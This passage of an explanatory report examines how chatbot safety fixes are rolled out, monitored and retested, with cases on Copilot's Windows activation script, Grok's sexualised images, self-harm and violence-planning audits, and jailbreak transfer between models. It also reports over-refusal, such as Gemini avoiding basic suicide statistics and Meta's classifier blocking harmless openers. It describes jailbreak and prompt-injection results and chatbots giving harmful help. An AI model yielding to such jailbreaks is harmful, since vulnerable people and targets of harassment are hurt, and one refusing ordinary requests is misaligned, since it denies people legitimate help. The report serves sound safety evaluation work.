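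Starting with a broad classifier and narrowing it later was a reasonable choice for biology. People notice a wrongful block immediately and complain, but a company may not learn about a harmful request that the classifier missed until somebody gets hurt. The argument is weaker for minor harms, where the company could start with a narrow rule and widen it if the fault continues.

### Releasing the fix in stages

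Offline tests only cover questions that testers thought of, and real users will ask different ones. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update, for instance, didn't measure sycophancy. A staged release gives the fix to a few users first, which limits the harm if the fix doesn't work.

A company can begin by running a new classifier on real requests without letting it block anything, so that engineers can review what it would have blocked. This works less well for a change to the model or system prompt, because the company has to generate a second answer to each request to see the difference. The company then turns the fix on for staff, then for perhaps 1% of users, and compares them with everyone else before expanding it.

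A small first group exposes false positives much better than missed misuse. In the same illustration, 1% of the traffic would be 100,000 requests. The classifier would wrongly block about 999 of them, enough to analyse, but would miss only about one of the 100 harmful requests. The company could then expand the release with a good estimate of how often the classifier blocks legitimate requests, but with almost no new evidence about security, which it needs red-teaming to get.

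Releasing a fix in stages also leaves most users on the faulty version for longer. That is tolerable for a fault like Copilot's activation script. But if the chatbot is giving users serious help with weapons, the company should send the fix to everyone at once, even if it blocks too much. When the company later relaxes the fix, it should release that change in stages.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

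After release, the company needs to track blocks, fallbacks and complaints for each subject and language, since an overall average can hide a total block on high-school biology. It should also have people or a slower, more thorough grader review a sample of the answers that got through. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could detect successful jailbreaks this way after sending the answer, even when checking every answer in real time would be too slow or expensive.

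Monitoring depends on logs, which can fail along with the safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use switched off blocking and logging for about 50,000 contractors. They generated around 133 million exchanges, and nobody could find the suspicious ones without going back to the raw transcripts. A company watching only the number of blocks could have mistaken this for a lack of misuse. It could catch such a failure by regularly testing the live system from each type of account with requests that the classifier should block, and raising an alarm if any gets an answer.

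Fallback to another model can also mislead people who test the live product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer. A tester who didn't search that log could mistake Opus 4.8's reply for Fable 5's. Through the API, a flagged request produced a refusal by default, so testing the same safeguard in Claude Code and through the API could give different results.

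The company should decide before release what would make it withdraw the fix. Otherwise, the team that built the fix will be judging its own work under pressure. What withdrawal involves can depend on the harm, as these suggested responses show.

| What monitoring finds | Activation fix | Biology classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The fix blocks far more harmless requests than the tests predicted | Withdraw it and rewrite the rule | Keep it while training a narrower version |
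| The bad answer is as common as before | Replace the fix | Return to the broader classifier, or block the subject |
| An old fault has come back | Withdraw the fix if the old fault is worse | Repair the old fault without removing the classifier |
| Blocks suddenly fall to zero | Check the logs and rerun the tests | Suspend access to the subject until the classifier works |

Each condition for withdrawing a fix needs a numerical threshold and a minimum amount of data. For example, Microsoft might withdraw the activation fix if Copilot refused to help more than 2% of customers with a genuine licence problem, based on at least 1,000 reviewed conversations. Without the minimum, two refusals among the first 20 customers would trigger a withdrawal, even though they could easily be due to chance.

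## Whether fixes hold beyond the reported case

A company's tests show how well a fix works on the prompts they include. People outside the company usually want to know more, such as whether the chatbot will still give the bad answer to someone who asks differently or tries a new trick. A fix can work in one of these situations and fail in another, so it helps to consider five questions separately.

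| Does the fix still work when... | Example after Microsoft's change to Copilot |
|---|---|
| the user sends the same words? | Somebody repeats the question from Reddit |
| the user rewords the request? | Somebody describes the activation message on their screen and asks how to remove it |
| the user applies the same technique to another topic? | Somebody asks for a script that unlocks other paid software |
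| the user tries another technique for the same harm? | Somebody uses a jailbreak to get the Windows script |
| the company has a newer version or a sister product? | Somebody asks the next Copilot model, or the workplace version |

Journalists covering Copilot tested little beyond the original wording, and even that gave conflicting results. Neowin's writer got a refusal, while Windows Central's journalist still got the script. A single retest is weak evidence because answers to the same prompt can vary. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) describes an experiment that collected ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and scored them. For nearly one in five prompts, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

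Fixes usually work less well when a request is reworded, as the unseen variants in the Rapid Response experiment showed. Anthropic's 99% figure for Fable 5 doesn't cover reworded requests.

### From one version to the next

Companies replace their models every few months, so a fix also has to keep working after the next update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models should not answer directly and labelled the replies by hand. They asked each question on its own, then again inside the most popular jailbreak from a large public collection. The table gives the percentage of questions that each version answered.

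| Model | Plain question, March | Plain question, June | With the jailbreak, March | With the jailbreak, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 5 | 78 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8 | 100 | 96 |

GPT-4 improved, answering about three quarters fewer of the plain questions and 60% fewer of the jailbroken ones. GPT-3.5's results changed by only a few questions either way, which could be mostly chance. More tellingly, a famous, public jailbreak still worked on GPT-3.5 almost every time three months later. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4, but the company didn't disclose what it had changed.

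An average can also hide old faults that have come back. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points between the March and June versions, yet 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of that change is randomness. On an opinion survey, Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs gave different answers 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. If refusals change similarly, a new model could refuse more harmful requests overall and still answer some that its predecessor refused.

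Those models are long out of date, but newer studies also find that known jailbreaks tend to work less well on later models. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods with 60 harmful questions on four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models. Success rates generally fell as the models got newer, most clearly within a single family.

Several of the methods also did much worse than their inventors had claimed, mostly because of stricter grading rather than better safeguards. Huang and colleagues counted a success only if the reply fully answered the original harmful question. Some methods rewrite the question so heavily that the model answers a different one, and looser graders had counted those answers as successes. The stricter rule applied to every model, so it doesn't explain the improvement from older models to newer ones. But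 the grader was a small language model. It matched human labels on about 95% of 330 difficult answers from GPT-4o mini, and it may be less accurate on other models' answers.

Small models sometimes resisted the jailbreak better than large ones because they couldn't follow its complicated instructions. A more capable successor might understand the instructions and comply, so improving a model could bring back an old jailbreak.

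Another worry is that newer models do well because their developers trained them on the standard test questions. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on jailbreaks, reports two tests of this. On a new set of questions that the models were very unlikely to have seen in training, the newer models' advantage shrank only slightly, from 40.2% to 36.0%. After the researchers trained two older models directly on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, jailbreaks still succeeded against them 32.1% of the time, compared with 19.8% against the best newer models.

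The new questions are the more convincing check, because both retrained models were small and may have had less room to improve. Together, the two results make it likely that most of the progress is real, but it is uneven. Jailbreaks succeeded up to 63% of the time against two of the newer models, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen-3-235B. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found that not every release improved on the last one.

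A model can change without getting a new name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in the developer interface. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The provider can update the model behind a name at any time, so a business that tested its chatbot in the first month might get no warning that its results no longer applied. Rerunning the tests on a schedule is the obvious precaution.

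A change in the test can also look like a change in the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which defines a standard test of jailbreak resistance, warns that the effects of method choices can be hard to tell apart from real differences in robustness. The two investigations of casino recommendations had this problem because they used different questions.

### Grok after the January restrictions

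Outsiders rarely publish careful retests of the fixes companies announce. The best-documented example concerns images rather than advice. In January 2026, after worldwide anger over Grok's mass production of sexualised images of women and some children, X announced new restrictions. It blocked Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts on X and added limits in unspecified places where such images are illegal.

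Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine of the agency's journalists tested Grok after the new curbs. According to the longer version of the story in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the six men and three women, in the US and the UK, uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and each other. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented scenarios in which the subjects had not consented. They didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

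Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the image would be used to degrade the person. When they tried again on 27 and 28 January, five days after first asking the company for comment, Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67%.

The fall from 82% to 67% might be an improvement, but it could easily be chance. If the two sets of prompts were comparable and the attempts were independent, the results are consistent with anything from a 3-point rise to a 32-point fall. X and xAI didn't say whether they had changed anything between the two tests.

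Grok didn't produce the requested image in 24 of the 98 attempts, but these failures are weak evidence of a working safeguard. It called the request inappropriate in only seven. In others it gave no reply, showed a generic error or drew a different person. A filter blocking the image might have caused the error, but so might a temporary fault, in which case the same request could work later.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined the same or nearly identical requests, so chatbots were clearly capable of refusing them. The reporters had not cleverly disguised the requests, and several prompts stated outright that the person objected.

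Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many sexualised images. The fix therefore seems to have worked fairly well on the public account, where X applied it, but the chatbot still had the fault. X had announced the block only for public posts, so the chatbot's results mostly show that the fix was narrow. Altered photos from the chatbot could still harm people when shared privately, such as among colleagues.

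Six months later, researchers at the security company Mindgard used a simple prompt to get sexual and violent images from Grok without explicitly asking for them, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The images included nude women and bloody body parts. The technique and, to some extent, the harm differed from those in the January scandal, which was about pictures of real people who had not agreed to them. Mindgard's finding suggests that Grok's image safeguards were still easy to get around, but it is weaker evidence that the January fix had stopped working.

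The percentages from these tests are weak evidence about written answers, because a company can use separate models and filters for images. But the gap between Grok's public account and its chatbot could occur just as easily with text, because each product can have its own system prompt.

### A software flaw for comparison

A fault in ChatGPT's ordinary software allowed a cleaner repair. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outside connections. It is meant to stop prompt injection from sending a user's private data to an attacker. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found a way around it. A flaw in how ChatGPT previews web pages inside a conversation let a page open a window outside the restrictions. Check Point told OpenAI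 privately, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

OpenAI made the change on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, so users presumably got it without installing anything. The fix also didn't depend on the model's judgement, because the app itself either allows a page to open such a window or blocks it. Once the app blocks it, an attacker gains nothing by rewording the text on the page. A tester can confirm the repair by running the original demonstration again, whereas confirming a change to Copilot's answers takes hundreds of attempts.

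Conventional repairs work less well against other routes to the same harm. A week before Check Point published its findings, a company called Parameter Labs described a separate flaw in the same preview feature that let an attacker take over someone's account by sending them a link to a shared conversation. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* reports that in February, before Lockdown Mode existed, OpenAI had fixed another flaw that let data leak silently from conversations. Each repair may have completely fixed its own flaw, but users' conversations were exposed to the next one until somebody found it.

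### How long experts need

For jailbreaks, the best measure of the remaining routes to a harmful answer is how long skilled testers take to find a new one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the effort required changed. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system, using a weakness that was already public. Getting them from another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak.

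That is about a fortyfold increase, and much of it probably comes from blocking the public methods. The institute doesn't name the two systems, so the comparison may reflect two companies' different efforts more than one company's progress. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to how much work companies put into them. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

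The extra protection also covers some subjects much better than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI explains that a company may build a classifier for just one category, which leaves the others with weaker protection. Some harmful requests got direct answers without a jailbreak. Nobody has published comparable times for piracy or illegal gambling, but companies have less reason to build strong safeguards there, so a jailbreak might take less than 10 minutes.

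Reported jailbreak times have not increased for newer models. The institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to CNAS. Jailbreaking Fable 5 took hours, or days for longer tasks.

Attackers improved between the two tests, which may explain why the time fell slightly, from seven hours to six. CNAS says that a new generation of attack methods in early 2026 made jailbreaks easier to find. If defences and attacks improve at the same rate, the time to a jailbreak stays flat, even though each new model would have taken much longer to jailbreak with the older methods. The two tests may also have covered different subjects.

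*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper on FAR.AI's comparison of models, reports no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. This seems to contradict the institute's result for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of the areas of misuse tested. The results probably differ because FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques, whereas the institute's experts could invent their own. GPT-5.5 may therefore have resisted the public techniques and still been jailbroken with a new one within a working day.

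Even when the techniques are public, the searcher's skill affects how many jailbreaks a search finds. On the two models that FAR.AI broke, a search guided by experts found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as a random search. A company that runs only a random search could badly underestimate how many remain.

Companies can respond to a new jailbreak by blocking that one method or by changing the design that let it through. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes both. Anthropic patched some weaknesses that government testers found in its early classifiers. When the testers developed a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed, the company decided that a patch wasn't enough and made a more fundamental change. Changing the design is slower, but it is more likely to stop techniques that nobody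 has reported yet.

OpenAI also searches for new jailbreaks itself. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It planned to continue such searches after release, and says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds safeguards and then retests. Publishing the retest results for each new model would help outsiders judge whether old fixes had lasted.

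### Who a higher cost stops

The pessimistic reading of this record is that fixes never end the problem. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and no set of examples marks that boundary perfectly, so some harmful requests will always get through. This view is supported by the institute finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and by the Inception jailbreak returning long after companies said they had dealt with it.

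On an optimistic view, fixes can be useful without ending the problem, because they make misuse substantially harder. Few people have the skills of the institute's testers, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Anthropic's severity scale is partly based on the same idea.

UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that a dangerous capability exists but attackers can't yet get it cheaply. Governments and companies can use that period to prepare. The buffer is limited, because people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and the developer can't patch copies already on other people's computers. The institute cites estimates that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. If so, a perfect fix to a closed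 model might delay a determined attacker by less than a year.

The biggest weakness in the argument that fixes help by making attacks take more effort is that people share jailbreaks. Somebody has to spend seven hours finding a jailbreak, but once they post it on a forum, the next person may need only a few minutes. The effort an ordinary attacker needs therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company notices and blocks shared jailbreaks. A model that takes experts a week to break could be less safe in practice than one that takes them a day, if the first model's maker leaves published jailbreaks working for months.

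How to judge a fix depends on who is trying to misuse the chatbot and how much harm one success can do. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people want an answer the company prohibits. Of these, 9,900 give up after one refusal, 90 spend ten minutes trying public jailbreaks, and ten are willing and able to spend several days developing a new one. A fix that blocks the plain question and every public jailbreak would stop 9,990 of them.

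That would be an excellent result for Copilot's activation script, since the ten who succeed get something they could have found with a search engine. A much weaker fix would work nearly as well if it covered the many ways ordinary people phrase the question.

Somebody trying to get around a gambling self-exclusion is more persistent. They may reword the request several times, so a fix that covers only one phrasing won't protect them much. They are still unlikely to spend seven hours developing a jailbreak. Even a short delay might help if the urge to gamble passes, though a search engine could lead them to the promotional pages.

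The optimistic reading only partly applies to sexualised images of real people. Much of the harm in January came from the number of images, and making them harder to generate would stop most casual users. But one persistent harasser can still seriously harm their target, so the remaining failures matter much more than they do for pirated software. Grok's chatbot still complied with about two thirds of plain requests in the later test, so it wasn't yet stopping most casual users.

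The pessimistic reading best fits requests for help with biological weapons. The ten people who keep going are the ones most likely to have the patience for the rest of the project, and a few days spent on a jailbreak add little to months of laboratory work. As the institute points out, a jailbroken answer may still be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. But a company can't treat stopping 99.9% of people as success when one of the remaining ten could cause mass casualties.

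## Why the same technique fails on a rival assistant

A jailbreak that works on one company's assistant may fail on another's because the second assistant is safer, because it lacks a feature the jailbreak needs, or because the tester tried only once and the failure was chance. People often assume the first explanation. The reason matters to the company repairing the first assistant, because it can copy a classifier that blocked the jailbreak but learns no fix from a chance failure.

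### Possible reasons and how to test them

| Possible reason | Test that helps to separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the attempt many times on both assistants and compare the rates |
| The rival has no safeguard there | Ask the plain question first, without the jailbreak |
| Different policy | Read both companies' rules, then ask about the subject in several clearly harmless ways |
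| Different refusal training | Compare the models through their developer interfaces, with search off and the same system prompt |
| An extra classifier | Look for a fixed block message or a reply that stops partway, then compare the app with the developer interface |
| Different search sources | Switch search off, then give both assistants the same documents |
| A missing feature | Try a harmless task that needs the feature |
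| An earlier quiet fix | Try the rival's older version, if the company still offers it |

When a technique fails on a rival assistant, the tester should first rule out chance. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) used a separate AI model to attack ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in conversations of up to 20 turns. The model made up to three attempts for each combination of product, access route, language and harmful goal. In 27% of the combinations, at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed. The share was 50% for Gemini, 35% for ChatGPT, 10% for Meta AI and 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the variation between attempts came from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time.

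ChatGPT and Gemini were each vulnerable to 62% of the attacks when tested through their developer interfaces. If every attack had that chance of success, a tester who tried one attack once on each assistant would get different results about 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38), even though the two are equally vulnerable.

The most misleading case is a rival that seems unaffected because it has no safeguard to get past. For example, several weaker models could reproduce the Fable 5 demonstrations. If they did so on request, a list of models "not affected" by the jailbreak could include them all, even though an attacker would get the same answers from them with less effort. Testers can catch this mistake by first asking the question without the jailbreak.

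Differences in policy between assistants are easiest to see in their answers to plain questions. In a 2025 study of questions about suicide, ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk ones, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Gemini avoided nearly every question on the subject, including some about basic statistics, according to FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*. Researcher Ryan McBain suggested that Gemini's approach may have gone "overboard". Either a rule against discussing suicide or an oversensitive classifier would explain Gemini's behaviour.

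A refusal's wording may help identify its cause, but it isn't reliable, because a model can write a plausible reason that has little to do with why it refused. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* describes some models refusing without explanation and others citing law, policy or safety.

Two assistants that use the same model can still answer differently because they search different sources. Copilot's casino recommendations, for example, may depend partly on which web pages it finds. Giving both assistants the same pages removes that difference. If only one still makes the bad recommendation, they handle the same sources differently.

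A technique can also fail because it depends on a feature the assistant lacks. The hidden lettering that stopped ChatGPT could not have affected an assistant that doesn't read images. A technique that relies on memories from earlier chats may work in an app but fail through the developer interface, which by default treats each request separately. These techniques could start working as soon as the assistant's maker adds the missing feature.

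Fixes are harder to identify when a company changes a model without saying which faults it repaired. Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated their tests through the developer interface. The overall attack success rate changed little, from 58% to 62%. But attacks meant to produce self-harm content succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts, down from 10 of 12, while those meant to get help with cyberbullying succeeded in all six, up from one of six. Someone testing an old self-harm jailbreak on the new model might have concluded that Gemini had always resisted it.

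### Which part of the product stopped the attack

Refusal training and classifiers are hard to tell apart from the chat window. Steel and colleagues therefore attacked three of the products through both the public website and the developer interface, where companies usually add fewer safeguards. The harmful goals included incitement to violence, help with terrorism and finding tools to make sexual images of people without their consent.

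| Product | Attack success rate, developer interface | Attack success rate, public website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | About 7% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

Claude and Meta AI had similar results on their websites for different reasons. Claude's model usually refused on its own, even through the developer interface. Meta's classifier blocked 87% of the conversations, often at a harmless opening message, so it presumably blocked some legitimate users too.

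ChatGPT's website looks safer than its developer interface, but the developer interface ran GPT-5.3-chat, while the website mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5. The difference could come from the model, the website's safeguards or both. Steel and colleagues also reached the developer interfaces through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

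In a policy memo on the audit, Steel and colleagues describe a fortyfold gap between products, but that figure compares Claude through the developer interface with Gemini on its website. When both were tested on their websites, Gemini's rate was about ten times Claude's, still far too large a gap to dismiss as chance.

Two assistants that use the same model can also behave very differently if their system prompts differ. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots on conversations about teenagers' mental health, with and without an instruction to take the user's age into account. Without the instruction, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The instruction lowered every chatbot's failure rate and reduced the average from 43.3% to 24.9%.

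The instruction worked much better for some risks than for others. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. A company that copied a safer rival's system prompt might therefore get only part of the rival's protection.

### Two jailbreaks that affected many services

Some jailbreaks work on several rival assistants. The CERT Coordination Center listed ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's assistant as affected by the Inception jailbreak, and all of these except Meta AI as affected by a second jailbreak reported with it. Nearly identical wording worked across the affected services, which the center took as a sign of a systemic weakness. It considered both jailbreaks low in severity on their own.

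Meta AI's absence from the second list is hard to interpret. The center gives no test results, so Meta AI may have resisted the jailbreak, or the reporter may not have tried it there.

The center said that affected companies had changed their services, but it lists the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "unknown" for both jailbreaks. Copilot is on both lists of affected services, but Microsoft has no entry. Readers can't tell which companies made changes, what they changed or whether anyone retested the services.

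The center lists DeepSeek's assistant as affected by both jailbreaks, but DeepSeek's status is "not affected" for Inception and "unknown" for the second. In its statement of 27 March 2025, DeepSeek argued that the model had invented the supposedly leaked system prompt, so the example was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability".

That distinction is reasonable for a security team, since a leak of real internal data would need a different repair. But "not affected" is the wrong label for someone asking whether the jailbreak could make DeepSeek give a prohibited answer. The company was disputing the type of fault, and it promised to keep improving the model's protection.

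### Tests on self-harm

Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, tried two scripted conversations on five companies' assistants. In each one, the user first stated an intention to harm themselves. The user later gave the questions a more innocent purpose but never withdrew the original statement. The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o with a paid and a free account.

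| Assistant | Self-harm conversation | Suicide conversation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, paid | Safeguard failed | Safeguard failed |
| ChatGPT-4o, free | Safeguard held | Safeguard held |
| Perplexity | Safeguard failed | Safeguard failed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Safeguard failed | Safeguard held |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Safeguard failed | Safeguard held |
| Pi | Safeguard held | Safeguard held |

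The two ChatGPT results are the most useful for explaining differences between assistants, because the company and the named model were the same. The free account may have had stronger safeguards. But after it reached its usage limit, the conversation continued with ChatGPT's standard model, so a different model may have produced some of the refusals. The difference could also be due to chance, since only one result was reported for each conversation.

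The pass and fail labels also cover very different responses. Claude was marked as failing the self-harm test, although Schoene and Canca say it gave only general academic information and no explicit methods. Paid ChatGPT and Perplexity gave much more specific and dangerous information. The researchers acknowledge that they had no rigorous threshold for failure. They also changed some prompts slightly for particular models. They write in their introduction that five of the six models gave harmful information in at least one test, but their results table shows only four.

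These weaknesses make the ranking unreliable, but they don't excuse the worst answers. A practising doctor confirmed that the information could lead to lethal harm, and the user had said at the start why they wanted it. Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions* (2025) reports that Schoene and Canca contacted OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity several times and got only automated acknowledgements.

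About a year later, the same researchers tested eight chatbots on 16 mental health conditions in hundreds of conversations. Most models now resisted repeated attempts to get around their suicide and self-harm safeguards, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. They did much worse on subjects such as eating disorders and substance use. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had an overall failure rate of 81%. Claude did best, and Grok performed as well as Claude's Sonnet model.

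This pattern suggests that companies fixed the failures that had attracted the most attention but not related ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had clear policies on suicide and self-harm, but these did not explicitly cover many of the other conditions. The companies did not answer the researchers this time either, so it is unclear whether they changed policies, training or classifiers.

Steel and colleagues also checked whether each public website offered a helpline or similar support during attempts to obtain self-harm content. Claude did so in 11 of 12 conversations, ChatGPT in six and Gemini in five. Meta AI rarely offered help because its classifier had already blocked 10 of the 12 conversations. Across all products and access routes, assistants offered help in 49 self-harm conversations, three of which still ended with harmful content, so an offer of help doesn't prove that a safeguard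 worked.

### Tests on planning violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with the broadcaster CNN in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios involving school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. In each scenario, two messages suggested that the user was considering violence, and two more asked for practical help. The researchers used accounts in the United States and Europe and tried each combination twice, collecting 720 answers, 72 from each chatbot.

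Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika also helped more than half the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in most cases.

Claude did better than the other chatbots, but it refused only 49 of its 72 requests, or 68%, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. It discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, so it apparently advised against an attack in a few answers without fully refusing.

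Snapchat's My AI did better than ChatGPT even though Gizmodo calls it "just a ChatGPT wrapper", an app built around OpenAI's technology. If that description was accurate at the time, Snapchat's instructions or filters may explain the difference. But the two products could have used different OpenAI models, as ChatGPT's website and developer interface did in the McGill audit.

The published refusals also suggest that the two chatbots follow different rules. One of Claude's refusals cited the pattern of the user's earlier questions. My AI said it couldn't provide information about buying guns, which might have applied to anyone who asked. Testers could distinguish these rules by asking the last question in a new conversation, with no sign of violent intent. If the chatbot answered, its original refusal would have been a reaction to the earlier messages. Another refusal would probably mean that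 it blocks the subject.

The Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", but doesn't give the company's specific objections. Gizmodo considered the tests limited in scope and statistical rigour. Two tries per combination are too few to rank chatbots with similar scores. Perplexity's lead over Meta AI in helpfulness, for instance, is about two answers out of 72. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is much too large to be explained by the small number of tries.

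Some requests were for ordinary information, such as a map or the location of a shop, which a user could find with a search engine. A chatbot would often be right to provide it, but the earlier messages in these tests gave a good reason not to. The scores mainly measure whether each chatbot connected the request with that context, so they don't show how it would respond to someone who hid their intentions.

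By the time the results came out, some of the chatbots had changed. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes. Google said the researchers had tested a model that no longer powered Gemini, and OpenAI said it had since strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. Anyone who repeated the test after publication could therefore have mistaken a recent fix for long-standing resistance.

### Why many jailbreaks work on several models

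Models from different companies can share a weakness because they process language in similar ways. A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers called internal representations. Prompts that the model treats as similar usually have representations that are close together. If two models place a disguised harmful request among harmless ones, the same disguise may work on both.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that the models' refusals wouldn't affect the result. For each model, they found the 100 prompts whose representations were closest to each prompt, then compared the resulting links between prompts:

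similarity = links found in both models ÷ links found in either model

If two models shared 60 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the score would be 60 ÷ (100 + 100 − 60), or about 0.43. Identical sets of neighbours would give a score of 1.

The researchers then gave all 20 models the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts and used another model to score ten answers to each. They checked whether a prompt's average score on one model predicted at least one harmful answer from another. Predictions were never poor between very similar models, though some less similar pairs also shared weaknesses. The link between similarity and shared weaknesses was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

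To test whether similarity was a cause or only a sign of some other cause, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, without showing it the other's answers to harmful ones. The two models' representations became more alike, and more jailbreaks worked on both. This is good evidence that similar representations help cause the shared weakness, at least in open models without the classifiers that protect many commercial products.

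The experiment also suggests that similar training data contributes to the overlap, since training on another model's ordinary answers was enough to increase it. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, which probably has a similar but weaker effect. But Angell and colleagues did not measure how much of the overlap between commercial models comes from shared data.

Similar refusal training is a plausible third cause. Steel and colleagues cite research which found that safety training mainly affects the opening words of a reply and can fail over a longer conversation. If several companies' training has that weakness, the same jailbreak can work on all their models. But the weakness isn't universal. The same attack method succeeded 62% of the time against Gemini and ChatGPT's developer interfaces, but only 2% of the time against Claude Haiku.

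Public competitions to attack AI agents (models that carry out tasks for users) also found attacks that worked on several models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) interprets this as a sign of shared vulnerabilities. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study of another competition, warns that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Some of the apparent overlap may therefore come from copying. Most models in that competition faced a similar number of attackers, so unequal attention probably doesn't explain why some resisted better than others.

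### Copilot and ChatGPT in 2025

In the Windows activation case, Copilot provided the script in response to a plain question, while ChatGPT refused. A difference in company policy could explain this, but it is not a very convincing explanation because Microsoft owns Windows and had good reason to oppose the script. More likely, Copilot had not learned to apply a policy against such scripts to an ordinary activation question.

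ChatGPT may have benefited from an earlier fix. Neowin reported that the old trick for getting Windows activation keys from it no longer worked, so OpenAI had a reason to train ChatGPT to refuse help with Windows piracy before the Copilot story appeared. If ChatGPT learned to refuse requests for keys, it could have come to refuse requests for scripts too, but Neowin doesn't establish when or how OpenAI made the change.

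Search is the other strong candidate explanation. Copilot cited the activation tool's own page, but nobody reported whether ChatGPT searched or which pages it found. If ChatGPT answered without searching, it wasn't given a page offering the script, and the same model might have given the bad answer with Copilot's search results.

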